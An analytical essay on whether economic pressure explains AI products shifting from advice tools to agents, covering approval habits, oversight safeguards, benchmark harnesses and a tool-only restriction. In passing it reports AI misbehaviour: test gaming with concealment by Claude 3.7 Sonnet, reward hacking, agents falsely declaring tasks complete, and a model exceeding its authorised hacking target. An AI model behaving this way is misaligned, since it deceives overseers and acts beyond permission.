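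The money also comes mainly from programming. According to Rijo, users of Claude's enterprise product who do not write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. Anthropic states in the prospectus that Cowork's adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same point after launch, but this growth started from a low base, and Cowork launched when Anthropic already had many more customers. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of all actions in early 2026 on the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude, and that no other field had more than a few per cent. Long coding tasks involve many small actions, which inflates software's share, but the gap is too wide for this to explain all of it.

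### How often people let agents act unapproved

Claude Code asks for approval by default, so its settings show which users have chosen to skip that step. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions.

Anthropic attributes the rise mainly to trust that builds with experience, but concedes that some users may be adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. The heaviest users may also be unusual. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day. Someone who relies on an agent that much may have disliked approving each action from the start. If so, the comparison partly shows who keeps using Claude Code,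 as well as how its users change.

The same experienced users interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic defines a turn as the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in.

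This is a reasonable reading, and it counts against the idea that people who turn off approvals have stopped paying attention. But stepping in is a weaker safeguard than approving each action, because a traveller who is only watching the screen may not see a payment until it has gone through. Most interruptions also had reasons other than preventing harm. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

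Agents also stop on their own to consult users. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In Anthropic's sample, the largest group of pauses (35%) offered the user a choice between approaches, while only 11% were requests for approval or confirmation. Offering a choice lets the user help direct the work without giving them a veto over each action.

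Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Human involvement was 87% for actions on the simplest tasks and 67% for those on complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

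Claude classified the actions behind these percentages, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying records. Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or simulated, or whether a person reviewed the result later in a system it couldn't see. A person counted as "involved" may have done much less than approve each action. A small share of actions can also affect a large share of tasks. At 0.8%, one action in 125 is irreversible, so if such actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 125 steps per job would take one irreversible step in each job.

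People can also leave an approval step turned on but stop using it to check anything. Wu and colleagues asked their 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or to outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

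The finished code may not show what the agent did while writing it. An agent can delete data or read a password and still produce a flawless program. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

The developers still kept some control. Wu and colleagues found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 53% restricted what the agent could access. More than half said they would grant more freedom to agents that stay within limits, show what they are doing or can undo it. But developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards.

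If people skip reviews when a missed error would do too little harm to justify the effort of reviewing, they should approve actions without close review least often where mistakes do the most harm. The lower figure for sensitive files fits that, but the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. They may use agents more or have other safeguards later in the process, but their answers are a reason to doubt that people skip reviews only where it is safe.

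Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, people who rushed and five respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. The sample does not represent developers in general, and people may misremember or play down how carelessly they click. Anthropic's records don't depend on memory, but they cannot show whether someone who clicked "approve" had read the request. The two sources suggest that the approval step is weakening because some users switch it off and many others leave it on without looking closely.

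### How long agents work alone

Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, during which the agent works alone, lasted about 45 seconds. Over several months, the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and almost every other part of the distribution was stable too.

The change was in the longest turns. In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that new users lowered the figure, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. It acknowledges that both explanations are guesses.

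The median turn length could stay the same even if each group of users hands over more work with practice, as long as cautious beginners keep arriving. Better models can also shorten turns by working faster or by dividing a task among several copies that run at once. An agent that did twice as much in half the time would look less autonomous if judged by turn length, so clock time is a poor measure of how much work people hand over.

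The best-known figures on this subject measure what models can do, rather than how far products have become agents. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 completes half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic has since replaced that model more than once.

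The five hours are how long a person would need for the task, though they are often misread as how long the agent works alone. An agent might finish the same task in half an hour or fail at it in ten minutes. METR also tests models under ideal conditions, with nobody to consult and no real consequences for mistakes. Customers use agents in messier settings, where users interrupt and mistakes cost money. The longest turns in Claude Code, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, therefore don't show that customers use only a seventh of what the model can do.

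The success rate matters just as much. No travel agency would hand its bookings to a system that gets half of them wrong. Suppose the risk of failure is the same for every minute of a task, and the model has a 50% chance of completing one that takes a person five hours. The chance of completing a task of length *t* hours is then

P(t) = 0.5^(t/5)

The table gives the longest task the model could take on at higher standards of reliability.

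| Required success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| 95% | 22 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

These numbers are only an illustration, because real tasks do not have a constant risk of failure. But they show that a buyer who needs 99% reliability may have good reason to keep checking every few minutes, even when a headline about the same model gives a figure in hours.

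This kind of test also has a ceiling. Once a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, testers can conclude only that its horizon is at least that long. They need longer tasks to learn more, and someone has to spend days doing those tasks to establish how long they take a person. The measurement is therefore least precise for the strongest models, which matter most for judging where agents are heading.

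Anthropic believes there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Besides METR's estimate, its evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly. If ability were what held people back, turn length should have jumped with each new model, so the smooth growth suggests that habits and product design matter too. But people switch to new models and come to trust them gradually, which would also produce a smooth curve. The claim may well be right for low-risk coding, though it is much less secure for work where one failure in twenty is too many.

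### Agents inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff have gone further than most of its customers in using AI as an agent. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026), which reports on the amended share filing. Staff also use Claude to run experiments, prepare training data, and automate evaluations and safety audits. Anthropic describes a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps build the next.

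The 90% figure measures whether Claude or a person wrote the code, so it doesn't directly measure how much of the work went ahead without a person's decision. Claude would count as the author even if an engineer had chosen the task, described the solution and rejected two attempts before accepting the third. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing work than writing code line by line, which means they are still supervising an agent.

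Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions and better results together are a stronger sign of autonomy than either alone. However, Anthropic did not give the initial success rate, and an average of more than three interventions per session means the agent was still far from working unsupervised.

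According to the filing, the value of Claude's work inside Anthropic has also exceeded the company's spending on employees, excluding pay in shares, since April 2026. Anthropic calculated this value by pricing its internal use as if it were a customer, so the figure measures how much computing the staff use, whether or not they use it productively.

Anthropic also reports that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to September 2026 was more than 45 times that of 2024. Over nearly the same period, its headcount grew more than fivefold and its quarterly revenue 86-fold, so revenue per employee rose up to 17-fold. Anthropic credits Claude with part of this. However, demand for its models would have raised revenue per employee even if staff had written all the code themselves, and these ratios can't separate the two effects. Code volume is also a doubtful measure of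 useful work. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of the developers they surveyed noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

An AI laboratory is also a very unusual customer for its own agents. Its staff know the product's weaknesses, arrange their work to suit it and pay no outside supplier for it. Their use of agents may show what other software companies will do in a year or two, but it is weak evidence of what a hospital or a law firm will do.

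### Finished work

The evidence on whether people benefit from letting agents act is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers reported that agents reduced their workload. But 63% found at least five of the ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. Their work had shifted from writing code to understanding code they had not written, which 59% rated as very or extremely demanding.

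The developers often found that agents declared a task complete when parts of it were missing or broken (41%) or produced plausible but incorrect results (39%). Such errors cause trouble because they are hard to see. Of those surveyed, 69% agreed that checking line by line could not keep pace with the amount of code agents produce. When they chose to do a task themselves, 59% said they did so because it would be faster or easier, and 38% expected guiding and correcting the agent to take more effort than the task.

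People's impressions of their own speed are unreliable too. Wu and colleagues mention an experiment in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had sped them up. The experiment used tools from early 2025, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The developers' mistaken belief is more relevant today, because most surveys of AI at work rely on such impressions.

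Tinkoff and colleagues found a similar gap in the McKinsey survey, where 80% of respondents thought AI had improved their own productivity but only 37% reported any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. That share was about the same as the 39% in the 2025 edition, a year earlier. Scaling of agents at large organisations rose by nearly half over the same period, with no visible effect on that share.

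Agents may still be useful despite this result, because the question covered AI of every kind and a firm may pass savings on to customers or spend them on computing. About one respondent in five reported that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Agents are also changing some purchases, as 32% of respondents reported that their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. Such a decision depends on the agents producing software that works, and it might look less wise once the organisation has to maintain that software.

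### A verdict on each gauge

The evidence is clearest on what products can do. Since early 2025, companies have added the ability to run code, operate applications and carry out long series of actions, and they now sell these features to office workers as well as programmers. The prediction that products would gain the ability to act has come true. Counting launches exaggerates the change only where a product is called an agent but can't act, or where customers never turn the features on.

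Use of AI agents and revenue from them have grown very quickly in software development and moderately in large companies. Use has hardly grown in small companies, and chatbots remain the most widespread AI product. The figures show that many people will pay for agents, mostly for software development, where results can be tested automatically.

AI products are acting without approval more often, but the prediction that approval steps would disappear has so far proved only partly right. Heavy users switch approvals off about twice as often as beginners, and many people who keep them on approve without looking. But a person appears to be involved in roughly three quarters of the actions that Anthropic examined.

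The length of unsupervised work is the weakest measure of how far AI products have become agents. Ordinary turns stayed under a minute throughout Anthropic's study period, while the longest turns grew and then shortened. The data also end in early 2026, before Anthropic brought agents into its main chatbot. Time horizons can't substitute for the missing data because they measure what models can do in a test.

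None of the four measures shows whether buyers leave advice-only products for agents of similar quality and price. Anthropic is now merging its two products into one application, so its sales figures are unlikely to provide that comparison.

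## Deciding whether economic pressure explains the shift

Many customers now pay for AI that acts, as the economic claim predicts, but they might be doing so for other reasons. Models may have become good enough for people to trust them to act. A new way of training models to reason may also have made them better at acting. Or investors and AI laboratories may have wanted agents and pushed them onto the market before there was demand. Each explanation would lead us to expect something different.

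| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Buyers wanted action | People try to build agents before the models are ready, and customers keep paying once the novelty has worn off |
| Models became competent enough | Use rises soon after reliability does, first in work where mistakes are cheap |
| Reinforcement learning improved reasoning and acting together | Models trained to reason become good at acting with little extra effort |
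| Investors and laboratories pushed agents | Companies announce agents before they work well, and many customers try them and stop |

More than one explanation can be true. The first two are compatible, because someone who wants an agent still has to wait for one that works.

### Why the change came when it did

In March 2025, Aguirre attributed the tool-like character of earlier systems largely to a lack of competence. If he is right, we can infer little about what buyers wanted from the years when chatbots only answered questions. A traveller willing to let an AI make her booking in 2023, for example, had no system that could do it reliably. Aguirre adds that such weaknesses, including making things up, had slowed adoption.

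*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay that predicts AI will spread through the economy over decades, described a similar gap when o3 was OpenAI's latest model. It called o3 a generalist agent but said it could handle only tasks where errors do little harm. Nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, although people find this easy.

Small gains in reliability can close such a gap quickly. If a system's accuracy on each step rises from 95% to 99%, its completion rate on a 20-step task rises from 36% to 82%. Sales could rise sharply over that range even if what buyers wanted stayed the same.

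Improved competence therefore explains the timing of the shift well, but it doesn't explain why companies used the improvement to sell actions, since a more reliable model also gives better advice. A company could have sold the traveller a better list of flights and left the booking to her. To sell the booking, it needed both a competent model and a reason to expect that she or her employer would pay for it.

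Aguirre's observation also weakens Karnofsky's expectation that tool AI would be the default. If general AI systems stayed tools mainly because they were bad at acting, that default was always likely to end once they got better at it.

### Buyers or investors

People wanted agents before agents worked. In 2023, programmers wrapped GPT-4 in a scaffold called AutoGPT, which was meant to pursue goals unaided, but early versions mostly failed. The laboratories had wanted agents for longer. According to Aguirre, the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all set out specifically to develop AGI. *AGI is not a milestone* quotes OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so autonomy was part of OpenAI's plan years before it had a chatbot to sell.

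The announcements also came before the products. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him and says that laboratories were building agents because users wanted them and investors were excited about them.

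Those reasons are hard to separate, because investors are excited mostly by what they expect buyers to want. Aguirre says companies hope to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating labour. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year. An assistant that makes her 10% more productive is worth about $5,000 a year to her employer, while a system that replaces her could be worth up to $50,000. An investor might back the replacement even if it had only a one-in-five chance of working. Such investors are responding to the savings in Branwen's argument before any customer has made them.

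If the forecast were wrong, customers who save money with agents would keep buying them, but disappointed investors would stop funding the attempt. Renewals are therefore better evidence of savings than first purchases are, but growth figures for agents combine the two. Suppose a product attracts 100 new customers in its first quarter, 200 in its second and 400 in its third, while half of the existing customers leave each quarter. The total still rises from 100 to 250 to 525, so a run-rate can more than double even when many customers try the product and give it up.

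For programming, lasting demand is the more likely explanation. Developers use agents heavily, the revenue is large, and tests catch many mistakes with little effort. Elsewhere, investor enthusiasm could account for much more of the shift. In the McKinsey survey, agents spread at large organisations, but the share reporting an effect on earnings did not rise. That could mean the benefits take time to appear, or that managers are buying agents because others are.

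### Where people still decide

If the economic claim is right, people should still be approving actions where a missed error would cost more than the review.

In medicine, the approval often comes from outside the firm. According to *AGI is not a milestone*, whether AI could do a medical researcher's job without a person depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. The essay argues that society should not and will not allow this. Greater ability would not remove that limit, because an AI system could propose a better drug than any researcher and still have to wait for doctors to agree to a trial.

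Lawyers can also use AI as a tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its leading model, quotes a research head at the legal software company Harvey, who praises Astra for noticing unsupported assumptions and turning gaps in a case into positions for a draft. A lawyer can check this work before filing anything. OpenAI chose the quotation to sell its model, so it is weak evidence of quality, but it shows that a legal customer values help with analysis and drafting.

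Both patterns occur in finance. High-frequency traders removed people from individual trades long before language models existed. Jane Street, a trading firm that OpenAI also quotes, praises Astra for its coding and its results on tests of trading intuition, neither of which requires it to place a trade.

In scientific prediction, a tool that only gives advice can remain competitive with an agent because the experiments that follow are slow. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives researchers information that they then use. Aguirre counts it among the narrow systems that are superhuman at their task, and notes that it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. If a scientist spends one minute approving an experiment that takes a week, the approval adds about 0.01% to the total time, so removing it would gain almost nothing. If an automated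 laboratory finished the experiment in five minutes, the same approval would add 20%.

Tool AI also still has a large general market. Chatbots were more widespread than agents in the McKinsey survey, though people sometimes use the same product as both.

A firm has little reason to announce that it has dropped or restored an approval step, so the best public examples come from companies that sell the models. OpenAI launched Astra with monitoring software that stops actions it classifies as potentially unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action before work continues. In products that customers build on Astra, the task stops. At launch, large organisations had no access until an administrator enabled it. OpenAI thus added checks as its model became more capable, although it says it is working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

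Astra can also ask a question in Codex and keep working on whatever does not depend on the answer. If the user does not reply, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits on consequential decisions. A travel assistant designed this way would choose an aisle seat without an answer but wait for one before buying a non-refundable ticket. This is close to what the economic claim predicts, since the assistant still pauses where a mistake would be expensive.

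Software can replace part of the human review too. Codex has an automated reviewer that can refuse an agent's proposed actions. In OpenAI's own test of its models, which used computer tasks selected to provoke unsafe behaviour, the reviewer cut the failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, from 22.0% to 4.3%, and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. It prevented far fewer failures with Astra, the better model, so a buyer who judged checks only by ordinary results would have less reason to pay for one. Because the tasks were deliberately difficult, these rates do not show how often either model fails in normal use.

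*AGI is not a milestone* predicts that businesses will have strong incentives not to use AI without adequate oversight, reinforced by regulation where necessary. Astra's safeguards are consistent with that prediction. But the oversight a business wants need not come from a person, and an automated reviewer avoids the delay that makes human approval expensive. The incentive to avoid costly mistakes therefore gives businesses a reason to keep human approval only while people catch enough errors that software misses to justify the delay.

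### How developers train models to reason

The third explanation starts from reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes the usual way to train them. Developers give a language model problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems. The model makes several attempts at each one, and reinforcement learning makes the successful attempts more likely.

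One form of this training, REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. A correct attempt earns a reward *r* of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. With *k* attempts, the training signal for attempt *i* is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets two right. Each correct attempt has a signal of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each wrong one has a signal of −2/7, or about −0.29, so training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), which used this method, likewise suggests that training helps most on problems the model already solves some of the time.

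The model's actions in this training are the words it writes, so it does not have to do anything in the world, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Aguirre reports large gains from training of this general kind. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56%, while its reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78% and 88%. The models also differed in other ways, so training may not explain the whole difference.

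Developers can use the same method to teach a model to act, replacing the mathematics problem with a task on a simulated website. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 to search the web and use other software during its reasoning. A shopper who asks o3 to compare washing machines still makes the purchase, but o3 can search several times before answering, using early reviews to help decide which features to look up next.

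A shared method made agents easier to build, but developers still had to decide to train them. The third explanation would be strongest if a model trained on mathematics became a good agent by accident, but *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* reports that adding tool use to a model that already reasons well is "not straightforward", because it means changing habits that earlier training has largely fixed. OpenAI likewise credits Astra's professional work partly to training aimed at that work.

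### The same model with and without help

If Branwen's claim about intelligence is right, systems that can act should also give better answers. The fairest test uses the same model, or versions of one model, and changes only the actions it can take.

*Learning to Use Tools* comes close with Countdown puzzles, in which a solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Versions trained on worked examples solved 26.4% of the puzzles on the first attempt without tools and 35.8% with them. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 50.6% and 56.6%. Tools added 9.4 percentage points before that training and 6.0 afterwards. Reinforcement learning added more than 20 points with or without tools, even though the versions without tools learned only by writing answers.

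*Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) found a similar ranking on harder mathematics and science questions. Models that combined long reasoning with tools did best, followed by models that only reasoned at length, then models that used tools without long reasoning. But one method in the comparison often led its model to run pointless code, sometimes just a single print command. The paper attributes this mainly to reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the work the reward was meant to encourage.

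Tools may also let models solve problems they otherwise couldn't. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared four versions of one mathematics model on a contest for strong school students. When allowed several attempts, the versions that could run code solved more problems than the others. This supports Branwen's broader view that a system benefits from choosing how to compute an answer.

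Larger models also benefit from tools. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the frontier of human knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page summarising Anthropic's tests, gives scores for Claude Mythos Preview with and without web search, code and a way to condense long working. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up there. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a page that tracks test results, lists DeepSeek's own figures for V4-Pro but doesn't describe the tools.

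| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |

These gains are real, but the known tools let a model look things up, calculate and manage its notes. Karnofsky allowed a tool AI to take safe actions to gather data, so a sensibly written tool-only restriction could permit all of them. The travel assistant gives better advice if it can search today's fares and add up the cost of luggage, but these scores provide no evidence that its advice would improve if it could also pay.

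The same applies to the refinement loops that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the defining theme of that year's work on its reasoning tests. In such a loop, a system proposes a solution and repeatedly improves it using feedback. A company can run the loop on its own computers and show a customer only the final answer.

Evidence for the narrower form of the claim would have to show that a system learned, by acting in the world without approval, something that an otherwise identical system could not have learned from records, simulations or approved experiments. The comparisons above do not test this.

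### Astra's two scores

The largest gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions. Players must explore each game, work out its goal and reach it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, found that people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for Astra on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra's best score was 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own way of managing context, the material a model has available as it works.

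Those two runs used different amounts of reasoning. The table compares the harnesses at the same setting and gives the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

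At maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with OpenAI's context management and no reasoning effort than on the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness, a comparison TNW had published without that caveat. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

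Both harnesses tested an agent, since Astra chose its own moves on each, so the gap between them doesn't prove that agency makes AI more intelligent. The main difference was memory. The standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra chooses to keep, while the other preserves Astra's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long. If anything, the standard harness leaves Astra more to decide about its own memory.

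An earlier experiment shows why memory matters. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI preserved its reasoning and condensed long records. Without those settings, the model had to work out the game again at each move and lost track of its oldest moves as the record grew. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning preserved, so unfamiliar test conditions probably explain part of the gap. OpenAI also had an interest in showing that the test harness caused its low scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with OpenAI's findings.

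The benefit of memory also depends on the model, so a gap measured on one model is a poor predictor of the gap on the next. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, access to saved files improved Fable 5's play in a card game three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

Testing the intelligence claim with these games would require keeping memory the same and changing who chooses the moves. Astra could recommend each move to a person who pressed the keys. If the person always followed the advice, the score should stay the same but the game would take longer, which is a disadvantage under the economic claim. Alternatively, Astra could study recordings of other players' games and then play without exploring. If it scored much lower than when it explored for itself, that would show that choosing its own experiments had helped it learn.

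Approving each move might not be very burdensome here. With OpenAI's context management and maximum effort, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline, so the approver would make about half as many decisions as a typical player. ARC Prize cautions that the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world. Someone approving payments or medical treatment would also have more to consider than whether the next move helps win a game.

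### A Bayesian example with invented numbers

The evidence supports the view that economic pressure is strong in programming, but its strength elsewhere is less certain. The example below uses invented numbers to show how to work out how much this should change someone's view of whether a tool-only restriction could last.

Start with three hypotheses, each with a probability of one third. Under the first, economic pressure is strong and no rule could resist it. Under the second, the pressure is equally strong but a rule could resist it. Under the third, agents are a passing enthusiasm. Suppose that widespread paid use of agents has a probability of 0.9 under each of the strong-pressure hypotheses and 0.3 under passing enthusiasm. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the evidence, then divides by the total:

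P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

| Hypothesis | Start | Probability of the evidence | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pressure, no rule could resist it | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 43% |
| Strong pressure, a rule could resist it | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 43% |
| Passing enthusiasm | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 14% |

The shift to agents makes passing enthusiasm a much less likely explanation, but it does not show whether a tool-only rule could have resisted strong economic pressure. No such rule was in force while agents spread, so the companies that built and bought them never had to obey, evade or overturn one. Strong pressure would have produced the same sales in either case.

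This holds for other starting beliefs too. Someone who began with 60% on irresistible pressure, 20% on resistible pressure and 20% on passing enthusiasm would end with about 69%, 23% and 8%. They would still think irresistible pressure three times as likely as resistible pressure. Any increase in their confidence that a restriction is futile would come only from passing enthusiasm having become less likely.

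The results also depend on the value of 0.3 for the probability of paid use under passing enthusiasm. That probability should be higher if investors can make agents widespread for a few years even when buyers gain little. Raising it to 0.6 changes the results in the table to 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. Good renewal figures would be a reason to lower it again.

Evidence from an actual restriction could distinguish between the first two hypotheses. This example assumes that a country's restriction would have a 0.1 probability of still being in force after five years with few violations if no rule could resist the pressure, 0.6 if a rule could, and 0.9 if enthusiasm for agents were temporary. Starting from the results in the table, that outcome would change the probabilities of the three hypotheses to 10%, 60% and 30%, respectively. If the restriction failed instead, they would be 67.5%, 30% and 2.5%.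 One such trial would be better evidence of whether a rule can last than another year of rising sales without one.

### Acting without lasting goals

A product may act without having lasting goals of its own. When a travel assistant buys a ticket, its goal comes from the traveller's request, and the next customer may give the same model the opposite request. Aguirre makes the same point about ChatGPT, whose user supplies the goal of each task. But he rejects the idea that AI cannot have goals of its own. He thinks examples are easy to produce, and that popular models rarely have such goals because developers train them out.

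*Aren't AIs just tools?* goes further and claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. Some users reported that it hid what it had done. This is good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. Because training has built the behaviour into the weights, it can recur in many conversations without the model carrying an aim from one to the next. Stronger evidence of a lasting goal would be a model pursuing the same unrequested end across unrelated tasks, even when this made it worse at them.

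An agent can also be dangerous while pursuing only the goal it was given. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond the target they were authorised to attack. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. The difference suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour, though this was one test, designed by the company that makes both models.

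Better memory could help an agent sustain a goal. In Codex, Astra can keep notes during long projects and search earlier parts of its work. An aim recorded in those notes could influence later steps even after the conversation no longer fits in the model's context. Researchers have to test whether a particular agent has such an aim separately from whether it can act.

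## Weighing the case that the shift undercuts a tool-only campaign

Someone who accepts that economic pressure helped agents to spread may draw a political conclusion from it, that nobody should bother campaigning for a tool-only restriction any more. The argument runs as follows:

1. Agents now earn money and have users.
2. A restriction would therefore take away something people have.
3. A company or country that kept to tools would lose to one that didn't.
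4. Campaigners should therefore spend their effort on other demands.

The surveys and sales figures support the first step, at least in programming. They cannot establish the other steps on their own, and none of them compares one campaign with another.

### Taking a product away

In 2023, a tool-only restriction would have taken almost nothing from the public, because hardly anyone had an agent that worked. Today, users could say exactly what the same law had taken from them, and the companies that sold them agents would have billions of dollars in revenue to campaign on their behalf. To that extent, the shift has made a restriction harder to pass.

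How much users would lose depends on the rule. A rule requiring a person to approve every action would mainly affect sessions that run without approvals, since people already approve at least some actions in most Claude Code sessions. The heaviest users would lose the most because they switch approvals off most often. Under a rule like Aguirre's, which exempts weaker agents, most of today's users would lose nothing.

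Governments have also restricted products with enormous markets, such as asbestos and leaded petrol. Tegmark compares the AI industry's reassurances to those of the companies that sold them. But drivers could switch to unleaded petrol, whereas a traveller who loses the booking assistant gets a list of flights and has to do the rest herself. A restriction should therefore meet the least resistance where a tool does nearly the same job as an agent, and the most where customers were paying to avoid doing the job themselves.

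### The exchange under Tegmark's essay

The claim that agents outcompete tools predates most agentic products. Tegmark posted *The Hopium Wars* on LessWrong in October 2024, four months before Anthropic released the first preview of Claude Code. The wiki entry *Tool AI* lists the post with 60 comments, several of which contained versions of the competitiveness objection.

A reader named Bogdan wrote that tool AI did not look competitive in the long run, and perhaps not even at the time. He asked where o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, would fit. Calling it tool AI seemed a stretch to him, and he saw no obvious way to give a confident numerical guarantee that it was safe. He said one could argue that it was too weak to do much harm, but that this argument would stop working for its successors. He asked whether the West was supposed to ban it and abandon that whole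 line of development. Tegmark replied to another part of the comment, about whether the public would vote to let machines replace humanity, and did not say where o1-preview belonged.

Bogdan's question is about the cost of showing that a model can be controlled, which is separate from the delay of waiting for people to approve its actions. A model that only answers questions needs no approval step, but Tegmark would still require its makers to show that they could control it. A rival that skipped this work would reach the market sooner, whether its product acted or only gave advice. The growth of agentic products suggests that people will pay to avoid doing the steps themselves, but it provides no evidence about what a guarantee of control would cost, because the sellers of these products have not had to supply one.

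Another reader doubted that self-interest would lead governments to do what Tegmark wanted. The reader argued that some leaders would risk losing control of AGI if they thought a rival would otherwise take over. A government could also set strict standards for consumer products while secretly building AGI for its military. The reader thought Tegmark's plan could work if each side could trust the other to apply its standards to everyone, but this would take an international agreement. It could also work if everybody knew that AGI was very likely to be uncontrollable, but that was the original point of disagreement.

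Another reader worried that researchers would keep finding cheaper methods even if every large training run stopped at once. The reader expected that within ten years a small private data centre could train a dangerous system, then a home server, then an ordinary computer. Governments would then have to police smaller and smaller machines, as well as inspect one another's secret facilities, and the reader thought somebody would defect.

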